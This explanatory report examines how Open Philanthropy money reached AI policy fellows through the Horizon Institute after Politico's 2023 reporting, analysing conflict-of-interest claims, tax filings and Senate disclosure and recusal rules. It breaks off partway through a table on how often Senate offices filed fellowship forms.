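# Funding transparency for AI policy fellows and analysts after Politico's 2023 reporting

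## What did Politico report in October 2023?

A policy fellow works full time in a government office or think tank for a limited period while an outside organisation pays or funds the salary. The sponsor is the organisation that runs the fellowship. The host office is where the fellow works, which may be a senator's office, a congressional committee, a federal agency or a think tank. Sponsors often pass on money from an original funder, such as a foundation, a company or a wealthy individual.

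In October 2023 an argument broke out in Washington over one such chain of money. It began with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which the reporter Brendan Bordelon published on 13 October. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that draws most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows working on artificial intelligence. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that few people outside the field had heard of. Open Philanthropy also had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that any AI law would bind. (The foundation has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025.)

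### Why Congress takes fellows

The arrangement is old and common. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists outside programmes in fields from health policy to child development. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a science nonprofit, has funded fellows for about fifty years, and in 2023 it placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and the agencies, as Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023). Horizon's group of about a dozen is small by comparison, but it differed in its subject and in how close its fellows were to the people writing AI bills.

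Host offices take fellows because they lack technical staff and the money to hire them. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when Congress closed it. The office produced some 750 reports and cost $22 million a year by the end, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a 2026 article in Transformer. A newer technology team at the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Transformer that the newer team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

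Travis Moore encountered the shortage of technical expertise in Congress about a decade before the 2023 dispute, when he was legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman and had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer the technical questions, so Moore asked a large technology company for help. His discomfort with doing so led him to found TechCongress, a sponsor that has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of its fellows want to stay in Congress, but just under a third do. Kosar complained that under the fellowship model, fellows leave after a year or two and Congress never builds expertise of its own.

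Even so, demand for fellows is strong. When Open Philanthropy first advertised its fellowship, it noted that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and that 100 offices had wanted one of 30 AAAS congressional fellows the year before.

### How the Horizon fellowship works

Horizon's co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the fellowship's three phases in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first spend roughly ten weeks in part-time, mostly online training on how the policy world works and how to write for it. Fellows and host offices then talk to each other to find a match. If both sides agree, Horizon funds the fellow to work full time in the host office for one or two years.

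Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for the 2023 round, describes how fellows were trained and placed. For the think tank and executive branch tracks, training took seven to ten hours a week, with one weekend online and another in Washington. Participants then had two months to find a host. They drew up a shortlist, and programme staff coached them for interviews, commented on their writing samples and introduced them to hiring managers. Anyone who failed to find a host left the programme. The congressional track was faster, with three weeks of full-time training in Washington alongside a partner organisation and three more weeks to match. Participants on this track were paid throughout. All 15 finalists in the first year found a place.

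Most fellows received $105,000 a year, and junior fellows, usually recent graduates in think tanks, received $70,000, plus money for health care. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the pay should not put people off, but should not attract people who would never work for a government salary afterwards. The programme has since grown, and has over 100 fellows and alumni according to Horizon's call for 2027 fellows, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. In the call, Horizon offers $130,000 to fellows and $190,000 or more to a new class of senior fellows.

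Horizon and the host office therefore split control over a fellow. Horizon chooses who enters the pool, trains them and helps them approach particular offices. The host office decides whether to take them and directs their daily work. Horizon's role in selection, training and placement can matter even if neither it nor its donors give fellows any instructions. When critics raise that role, Horizon and the host offices point out that the offices choose their fellows and direct their work.

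### From foundation project to separate nonprofit

The fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, which invited applications for the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021, with a deadline of 15 September. The foundation said publicly that it was offering the fellowship because it counted the long-term effects of technologies such as AI and biotechnology among its top priorities, expected US government policy to shape them, and wanted people who cared about those effects to try policy work.

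In January 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for the first class, to cover grants to fellows and some of their host organisations, and the cost of running the programme. Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks, among them the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Three went to federal agencies and two to Congress, one in Senator Martin Heinrich's office and the other with a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Open Philanthropy's public page listed the fellows' names, biographies and host offices, with ten as AI fellows and five as biosecurity fellows.

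Zwetsloot ran this first round. He had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had seen technically strong applicants there lose out because they lacked policy experience, and had found few programmes to send them to. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity for one, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project, with the understanding from the start that it would become a separate organisation with several funders.

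That organisation was Horizon, which started in 2022. Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" it. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, said Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but stressed that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." The two descriptions are compatible, since a foundation can pay for a programme and give it a home without making its day-to-day decisions.

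Neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy would tell Politico how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy in October 2023. Levine called the later spending "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer. Tax filings give a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile that compiles them, lists $11.8 million under 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. That is the largest single gift and about 39 per cent of the $30.1 million in grants the profile records for 2022 to 2024. Several of the other large sums came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose host is listed as the giver in public filings, so the filings don't show who supplied that money.

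### The fellows Bordelon found

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead work on AI legislation. Each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Bordelon also reported that there were current and former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and at think tanks including the RAND Corporation. He gave the legal basis as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits and other bodies lend staff to federal agencies.

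He drew on documents, interviews and web pages. Horizon's website listed many of the placements and the Blumenthal fellow's previous job. Photographs from inside a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. An Open Philanthropy page described congressional fellows as "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues." In a Google document from August 2022, the foundation wrote that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023 Horizon's fellowship page no longer carried that language, though Open Philanthropy had used similar terms in its public call two years earlier.

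All this establishes where the fellows sat much more firmly than what they did there. The line about drafting legislation came from a description of what congressional fellows in general could expect, which Open Philanthropy wrote before the first of them had started. Politico itself wrote only that the fellows "appear to be taking direct roles" in writing AI bills, and the host offices gave it little to go on:

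- Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan.
- Heinrich's said that the fellow always worked under senior staff.
- Young's said that the fellow there specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking."
- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on policy around the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductors and research.
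- Rounds's office did not reply.

The article contains no bill text written by a fellow and no instruction from a funder to a fellow. Bordelon could not rule out either, because the offices would tell him so little.

### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The placements became news because of the second half of Bordelon's reporting, which covered the foundation's links to AI companies. The foundation had several kinds of links to them in October 2023.

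Open Philanthropy's main link to OpenAI was a $30 million grant in 2017, which Levine described as support for safety work, "not an equity investment." OpenAI was also connected to Moskovitz through Asana, the software company he founded and ran. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Asana in 2016, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both companies.

The links to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, though Politico did not report his share. Unlike a grant, the investment could make money, but Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would go "entirely" back into philanthropy and that he had invested for the same reason he donated, to make advanced AI safer. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members, though Levine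 said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was a former roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Apart from the Blumenthal fellow's old job, none of these ties linked an AI company directly to a fellow. The others ran from the company through Moskovitz or a senior colleague to the foundation, then to Horizon, and then to the fellow in a Senate office. A reader may consider these ties too indirect to matter or object to them because they are indirect.

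### Reports before and after

Before Bordelon's story, Alex Thompson had published a similar one in Politico on 28 March 2022, about Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and a large investor in AI, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. More than a dozen officials in the 140-person office had been associates of Schmidt's, according to a passage quoted in the House Republican Conference's *Biden's Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* (2022), a partisan release. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* recounts that Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had paid the salaries of at least two employees there through a fellowship programme. One was Marc Aidinoff, by then the office's chief of staff. Winters (2022), a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, noted Thompson's report that the office's own legal team had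 urged a staff member to withdraw from a fellowship backed by Schmidt's money.

Schmidt Futures replied the same day in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) that Thompson had misrepresented the relationship, that the science office was "chronically underfunded", and that outside organisations had supported it for decades. On 22 December 2022, Thompson published another article, about dozens of jobs across the Biden administration that Schmidt was helping to fund. Senator Chuck Grassley later cited both reports in a letter to the science office about its outside staff.

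On 3 December 2023, seven weeks after the Horizon article, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 per cent of the funding for six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Senate offices that October. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Mundie proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies to contribute. AAAS said that the companies had no part in choosing fellows or offices. Horizon contributed $150,000 of what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds." Two of the six fellows went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

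The second report complicates the first because company money reached the AAAS fellows through only one organisation, a much shorter route than any Bordelon had traced from Anthropic or OpenAI to a Horizon fellow. Yet other outlets had already taken up the Horizon story, and in sharper terms. Four days after it appeared, Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, told readers of Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington." "Covertly" was Lazzaro's word; Politico had quoted critics who called the funding hidden, alongside denials from Levine and Zwetsloot. The newsletter left out those denials and never mentioned Horizon. The Chronicle of Philanthropy interviewed Zwetsloot at length at the end of November and asked him directly about bias.

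Critics used the October article to argue that the fellows' funding created a financial conflict of interest, that it slanted Washington's AI agenda towards long-term catastrophic risks, and that paying the fellows through Horizon hid where the money came from.

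## Was there a conflict of interest, and how did Horizon answer?

Tim Stretton directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group. Stretton told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress to potentially write new laws" and called this a conflict of interest, meaning a situation in which a person's official work could benefit someone who pays them or has ties to them.

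Stretton wanted congressional fellows to stay off any issue where their funder has specific policy interests, and not to draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably make money. Read strictly, the first limit would keep a fellow paid by a health foundation from working on health bills, and many long-standing fellowships would violate it. The second limit is narrower, and it applies to Horizon only because of Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic.

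A foundation paid for Horizon's programme and the host offices picked the fellows, so describing it as "the AI industry inserting its staffers" goes too far. Some fellows had come straight from large AI companies, however. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot whether that gave the companies undue influence, he said that former employees don't necessarily support their old employers, and that some are "quite critical based on what they've seen there."

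Horizon had a more direct link to an AI company through its own board than any through Moskovitz. Civic Intelligence, a site that reproduces nonprofits' tax filings, lists three voting members for 2022: Zwetsloot, his co-founder Joan Gass, and Helen Toner, who was also a director of OpenAI at the time. Toner was willing to oppose OpenAI's leadership, though, and voted to remove Sam Altman as its chief executive in November 2023.

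Levine told Politico it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. That may well be true, but a conflict of interest can exist whatever the motive. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case even if nobody has shown that greed would sway the ruling. Moskovitz's pledge to put any Anthropic returns back into philanthropy is a stronger response because it addresses who would end up with the money. In 2023, though, it was only a pledge, and it covered only his own investment, not any financial interest Karnofsky had through his wife, who was Anthropic's president.

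### Would licensing have helped OpenAI and Anthropic?

In 2023, the argument about who stood to gain focused mostly on the licensing plan Blumenthal had proposed with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for such a licensing system. Raji told Politico that only some companies could handle the requirements, and that the result "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further."

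Levine argued the reverse, writing that rules aimed at the most capable models would put costs "specifically" on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems would avoid those costs and gain an advantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed, arguing that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already ahead.

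Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different competitors. If a licence is required only above some level of capability, a small firm well below that level pays nothing, as Levine said, and may win customers from a licensed rival that has to pass its costs on. Raji's argument applies to a firm trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would have to exceed that level and then pay much the same fixed costs of testing and paperwork out of a much smaller income. How the two effects balance depends on where the law sets the threshold and how much compliance costs, and neither side gave Politico figures for either.

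The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI developers, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners." Anthropic had the closest ties to Open Philanthropy and was supposed to profit from licensing. Clark's opposition is therefore some evidence against a scheme run on Anthropic's behalf, though critics could reply that a company may profit from a rule it did not ask for.

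Researchers at organisations that Open Philanthropy funded did lobby for licensing, or came close to it. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, described it as "not a RAND report", and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email, said the document was not final, and denied that funding affected its recommendations. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that April for work on risks from advanced AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. But none of these people was a Horizon fellow, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on the licensing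 plan.

The evidence is firmer about fellows' work on a later issue, the export controls that stop advanced chips from reaching China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in late 2025, quotes two profiles from Horizon's own website. One fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another researched the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to put American buyers ahead of foreign ones for top chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

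Anthropic also wanted export controls and had written to the Trump administration in favour of keeping them. By Stretton's wider standard, these fellows should have been working on something else. But national security hawks wanted the controls for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits, and an office that already favoured the controls could have assigned its fellow to work on them. Still, the overlap shows that fellows worked on matters of interest to a company in which Horizon's largest known donor had invested.

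### What happened to Moskovitz's Anthropic stake

Moskovitz acted on his pledge in 2025 by transferring his Anthropic shares, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). This weakens the charge that he funds AI policy work to make himself richer, since he has given up the shares that would have done so.

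If the charity holds shares in Anthropic, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Foundation staff care about having a larger budget, even though they don't personally keep the gain.

Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, any shares the charity still holds have had a public price, which can move when Congress or an agency acts. They should also be easier to sell once any restrictions on early shareholders lapse. The transfer alone did not fully remove the financial interest, but selling the shares and spreading the money across other investments would.

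### Did the fellows slant the agenda?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian were at least as worried about what lawmakers would focus on as about the funding. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and focuses heavily on the risk of human extinction. Raji told Politico that the network's picture of AI was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing." She feared that lawmakers would neglect biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian called the extinction scenarios "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely they were and on what basis.

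How much the funding matters depends largely on whether Congress can deal with both catastrophic risks and other AI problems. RAND's spokesperson said analysts could and should discuss both. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress had too short an attention span for technology: "There's a sense that we get one shot". If he is right, a funder could crowd out other issues without saying anything false, by paying for more people to work on its own priorities.

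Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that it did not direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon took no policy positions and did not pass any on to fellows. He gave examples of fellows' work, including auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and Russian biotech research. One fellow had helped run a federal programme that handed out free Covid tests and masks. The equity work is the kind Raji wanted more of, but a few examples chosen by the programme's director can't show the overall balance of fellows' work.

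The statement about screening needs the most care because the programme's documents changed over time. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for the first class, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, listed three selection criteria besides seniority, the first of which was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral aims.) The call also described the fellowship's purpose as growing the community of people working at the intersection of US policy and the foundation's longtermist work.

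The foundation used milder language in the August 2022 document that Politico found. It still welcomed people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but said it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation." On the page for the second round, Open Philanthropy set an even looser criterion that anyone with a strong technical background could meet. It asked for interest in, experience with or expertise relevant to the long-term effects of these technologies.

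Selecting for "alignment" with a foundation's "priorities" goes beyond selecting for interest in a subject, since someone can study catastrophic risk and conclude that people exaggerate it. For the class that started in 2022, at least, that criterion is hard to reconcile with the claim by both organisations' spokespeople that neither screened for beliefs. There is no comparable document for later classes, which Horizon chose. The Washington Examiner quoted a source close to Horizon who said that fellows held a wide range of views. The Examiner also noted that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation, and counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Views on AI risk do not follow party lines closely, so the count is weak evidence of what fellows believe, but it makes it harder to portray them as one camp's staff.

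The host offices offered a different defence, saying that elected members and senior staff made the decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson called the senator "the decider of the policy and the work he pursues." Blumenthal's said that he made "his own, independent decisions" and put consumers ahead of industry. Young's fellow was then focusing on the senator's role on a national biotechnology commission. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under policy staff to advance the committee's priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness.

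This supervision would probably stop a fellow from adding a clause to a bill unnoticed. It protects less well against the influence that worried Raji and Venkatasubramanian. Offices take these fellows because their own staff lack the technical knowledge, so a supervisor may struggle to notice which risks a briefing leaves out. That makes "the senator decides" a weaker answer than the offices suggested, though the problem isn't unique to Horizon, since permanent staff and lobbyists can slant a briefing too.

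Open Philanthropy did influence the agenda, and most of the influence Politico documented came through think tanks. The foundation had given Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and RAND more than $15 million in 2023. Researchers from both testified to the Senate about long-term AI risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Both institutions said they controlled their own conclusions, and Levine said the foundation also funded groups that did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Nobody has produced a case of a fellow shifting an office's attention from present harms to distant ones.

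### Was the funding hidden?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC having "some ostensibly arm's-length foundation" pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. He called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." Venkatasubramanian told Politico it was "all kind of hidden."

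Much of the information about the fellows' funding and placements was on public websites. The first class was called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, an unlikely choice of name for anyone trying to hide the foundation's involvement. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists the amount given for that class and each fellow's host. Horizon also published placements, and Politico relied on Horizon's website.

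Skaggs's comparison fits the effect of moving the fellowship to Horizon better than the motive. After the move, a lobbyist or constituent who met "a Horizon fellow" would have had to look up who funded Horizon. But the founders had planned from the start to set up on their own, which is an ordinary reason for the move. The comparison also overlooks that AIPAC exists to lobby Congress, whereas Horizon reported no lobbying on its 2022 tax return.

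Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit filings, lists fellowship grants in Horizon's 2023 accounts of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress. Someone paid from one of those grants might appear under a third organisation's name, with Horizon and its donors further up the funding chain.

Horizon was much less open about amounts. Zwetsloot did not answer Politico's question about Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's funding. Seven weeks later, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had provided launch grants and that Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. He also described a written fundraising policy, under which Horizon works independently of its donors and refuses money from anyone who appears to want "specific policy outcomes" from the fellowship. An editor's note named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family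 Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

That policy would stop a company from offering money for a fellow who opposed a particular bill, but it would still allow funding from Open Philanthropy, which did not ask for a particular law and said it wanted more people in government who cared about the long-term effects of AI. The critics mostly objected to this general kind of funding.

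### What the tax filings show

Zwetsloot did not give the answer, but it can be worked out for Horizon's first year. American charities report their large donors to the tax authorities but may withhold the names from the public copy, as Horizon did. Its 2022 return, which Civic Intelligence reproduces, records contributions of $11,937,990. Grantable's list, compiled from the donors' side, shows $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which together exactly match the total on Horizon's return.

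A second number on the return confirms it. Charities of Horizon's type must add up the part of each donor's gifts that exceeds 2 per cent of the charity's total support, and report the sum. Horizon reported $11,599,230. Adding 2 per cent of its total support, $238,760, gives $11,837,990, which is exactly the Good Ventures gift. Only one donor can have exceeded the 2 per cent threshold, because two would together have had to give more than Horizon received.

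Essentially all of Horizon's 2022 contributions came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and its sister fund. Gass signed the return on 12 September 2023, a month before Politico's article appeared. Horizon had spent very little by the end of 2022 and carried $11.7 million into 2023, nearly three times its 2023 spending. Politico therefore had good reason to describe the fellows as funded by Open Philanthropy.

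The data for later years are harder to interpret. The table compares the contributions Horizon reported with the grants Grantable assigns to each year. The contribution figures come from Civic Intelligence, Cause IQ and Grantable's financial summary. The 2024 contributions are estimated by subtracting investment income from total revenue.

| Year | Contributions Horizon reported | Grants Grantable dates to that year | Horizon's spending |
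|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $6.6 million | $0.2 million |
| 2023 | $3.9 million | $12.0 million | $4.2 million |
| 2024 | about $12.6 million | $11.5 million | $5.2 million |
| Total | about $28.4 million | $30.1 million | $9.7 million |

The totals come within $1.7 million of each other, but the years don't match. Grantable dates the Good Ventures gift to 2023, whereas Horizon booked it in 2022. Grantable also dates $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to 2022, but that sum is too large to fit Horizon's figures for either 2022 or 2023. The money may have come in instalments. Donors and recipients also often use different accounting years, and some grants in the donors' latest filings may not have reached Horizon until 2025. Open Philanthropy's first $2.9 million is separate, since it went mainly to fellows and their hosts and not through Horizon. It brings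 the documented support from Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations to about $14.8 million.

About $17.7 million of the $30.1 million, or 59 per cent, came from organisations that host donor-advised funds. The largest were National Philanthropic Trust, with $7.5 million, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and Vanguard Charitable, with $3.4 million. Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations certainly supplied about 40 per cent of the recorded total, and their share would be 98 per cent if all the money from the donor-advised hosts were also theirs. Their actual share is very likely well below 98 per cent. The Lonsdale fund does not appear under its own name in Grantable's list, so its money probably came through one of these hosts. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has also recommended Horizon to its members.

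Horizon began with a single dominant donor, and by the end of 2024 it held $19.9 million, nearly four years of spending at that year's rate. Reserves of that size would make it easier to refuse a demanding donor. The filings don't show whether a person with a stake in an AI company gave part of the $17.7 million, or whose money paid for the fellow in a given office.

Horizon now states that it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), a profile on a site for charities seeking grants. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. Refusing corporate money rules out donations from OpenAI or Anthropic, but not from a founder, employee or investor whose wealth is in the company's shares. If that person gives through a donor-advised fund, the public filings will show only the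 name of the organisation that hosts the fund.

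## What must a fellow disclose, and when must they step aside?

The Senate, the House and the federal agencies have separate rules for people paid by outside sources. To compare them, suppose Horizon pays a fellow $130,000 a year, its rate for the 2027 class, and the fellow works on a plan to license developers of the most capable AI models. The fellow works first for a senator, then for a House member, then in the agency that would issue the licences.

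Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) as the law that lets Horizon pay fellows in Congress as well as in agencies. Fortune (2023) and the Washington Examiner repeated this, but the text of the Act gives it little support. The definition of "Federal agency" in the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources office, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. Members' offices and committees are not listed, and they don't much resemble the legislative bodies that are.

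Congress accepts fellows under its own internal rules instead. The Act would therefore cover the example fellow only in the agency job, and the safeguards of an IPA assignment would not apply in either congressional office.

### In a senator's office

Senate Rule 38 bars private money from supporting official Senate work. Fellowships are an exception if they are "primarily of educational benefit" to the fellow, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. The supervising senator decides whether a programme passes that test, and gains a free member of staff if it does.

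The U.S. Senate's *Political Fund Activity; Definitions* (Rule 41) requires two forms. A fellow who works full time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct (Form 41.4). The supervisor must report who pays the fellow and how much (Form 41.6). This report is due when the fellow starts, at the end of every quarter and when the fellow leaves. It covers anyone who works for more than four weeks on outside pay, unless they normally work less than eight hours a week.

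For the example fellow, the supervisor would write "Horizon" and "$130,000". That would satisfy the rule, which covers the source of the fellow's compensation but not the source of the sponsor's money, so the form would not have to show that Open Philanthropy had funded Horizon. For a fellow paid from Horizon's grant to TechCongress, the form would not have to mention Horizon either.

A separate report covers a fellow's own assets, debts, outside positions and sources of income. The Senate requires it from fellows whose pay, including money from the sponsor, reaches a threshold, which is $151,661 for 2026 according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026). A salary of $130,000 is below that. According to the call for applicants that Binghamton University posted, Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development, which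 brings the total to $150,000, still below the threshold. Horizon also offers up to $3,000 for relocation, and the full amount would put a fellow above the threshold if the committee counted all these payments as pay. The new senior fellows, who are paid $190,000 or more, would have to file.

The fellows in Politico's story were further below the public disclosure threshold. Most earned $105,000, while the threshold for 2023 was $141,022, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Financial Disclosure Instructions for Calendar Year 2023* (2024). This matters most for someone like Blumenthal's fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI and, on the standard salary, would not have had to publicly disclose any shares kept from that job. There is no evidence that the fellow held any, but the public had no way to check.

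### Does the Senate's recusal rule reach a foundation?

The Senate also limits what fellows may work on, but the ethics committee's page states the limit in two different ways. In the main text, a fellow funded primarily by "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. In the questions and answers, a fellow may not work on issues related to the interests of any "outside entity" that funds the programme. The committee also tells fellows to avoid even the appearance of a conflict with their sponsor.

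Horizon, the sponsor, says it takes no policy positions, so it is hard to identify an interest of its own that the licensing bill would serve. It is harder to rule out such an interest for Open Philanthropy and its donors. Given the sources of Horizon's 2022 contributions, a strict reader could say that its first fellows depended primarily on one couple's money. Public filings can't settle whether that was also true in later years, because of gifts made through donor-advised funds.

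The wording may have become stricter on this point. In 2016 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Stretton's organisation, quoted the Senate's ethics manual as covering "the individual company or industry providing such funding". The current guidance has a comma after "individual", which makes an individual a separate kind of funder. If the change was deliberate, the rule now comes closer to covering a donor like Moskovitz.

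The committee's guidance does not define "interest". If it means a financial interest, the rule might have covered Moskovitz's Anthropic shares while he held them, provided the committee traced the fellow's funding through Horizon and the foundation to him. If it includes a policy goal, Open Philanthropy's published concern with advanced AI would keep the fellow off the licensing bill and most other AI work.

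The broad reading would make many ordinary fellowships unworkable, and the Senate Select Committee on Ethics doesn't seem to hold it. In a 2021 guide for office administrators, the committee gave a foundation as its example of a fellowship sponsor, without warning that foundations usually have policy goals. A narrower, mainly financial reading is more likely. But the committee keeps its advice to offices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Heinrich, Rounds or Young asked about their Horizon fellows or what answer they got.

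In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, testimony to a House committee, Stretton addressed why an office should have an expert who can't work on the subject they know. He answered that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, "not to provide free labor for congressional offices." That reasoning works for an engineer whose company sends them to learn how Congress operates, but less well for Horizon's fellows, since offices want them for their knowledge of AI. An office that followed Stretton's rule strictly would lose most of its reason for taking a Horizon fellow.

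The duty to step aside is clearer when a fellow looks for their next job. Once a fellow is considering an actual offer, they must tell the supervising senator and stay out of work that involves the prospective employer. If the example fellow received an offer from Anthropic, they would probably have to stop working on the licensing bill at once, even though years of funding from an Anthropic investor's foundation might never require that.

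### How often Senate offices filed the forms

POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, published in 2018, measured in two ways whether offices complied with the rule requiring public reports on fellows. The researchers first collected the 442 reports that the Senate's Office of Public Records had received between 22 April 2016 and 31 July 2018. About 14 per cent left out the source of the fellow's pay, and about 14 per cent left out the amount.

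Those figures cover only filed forms. To find missing ones, POGO searched the Senate's forms for each former fellow named on lists that two sponsors had published.

| Sponsor and years | Senate placements listed | At least one required form | Both required forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, 2008 to 2018 | 230 | 42% | 30% |
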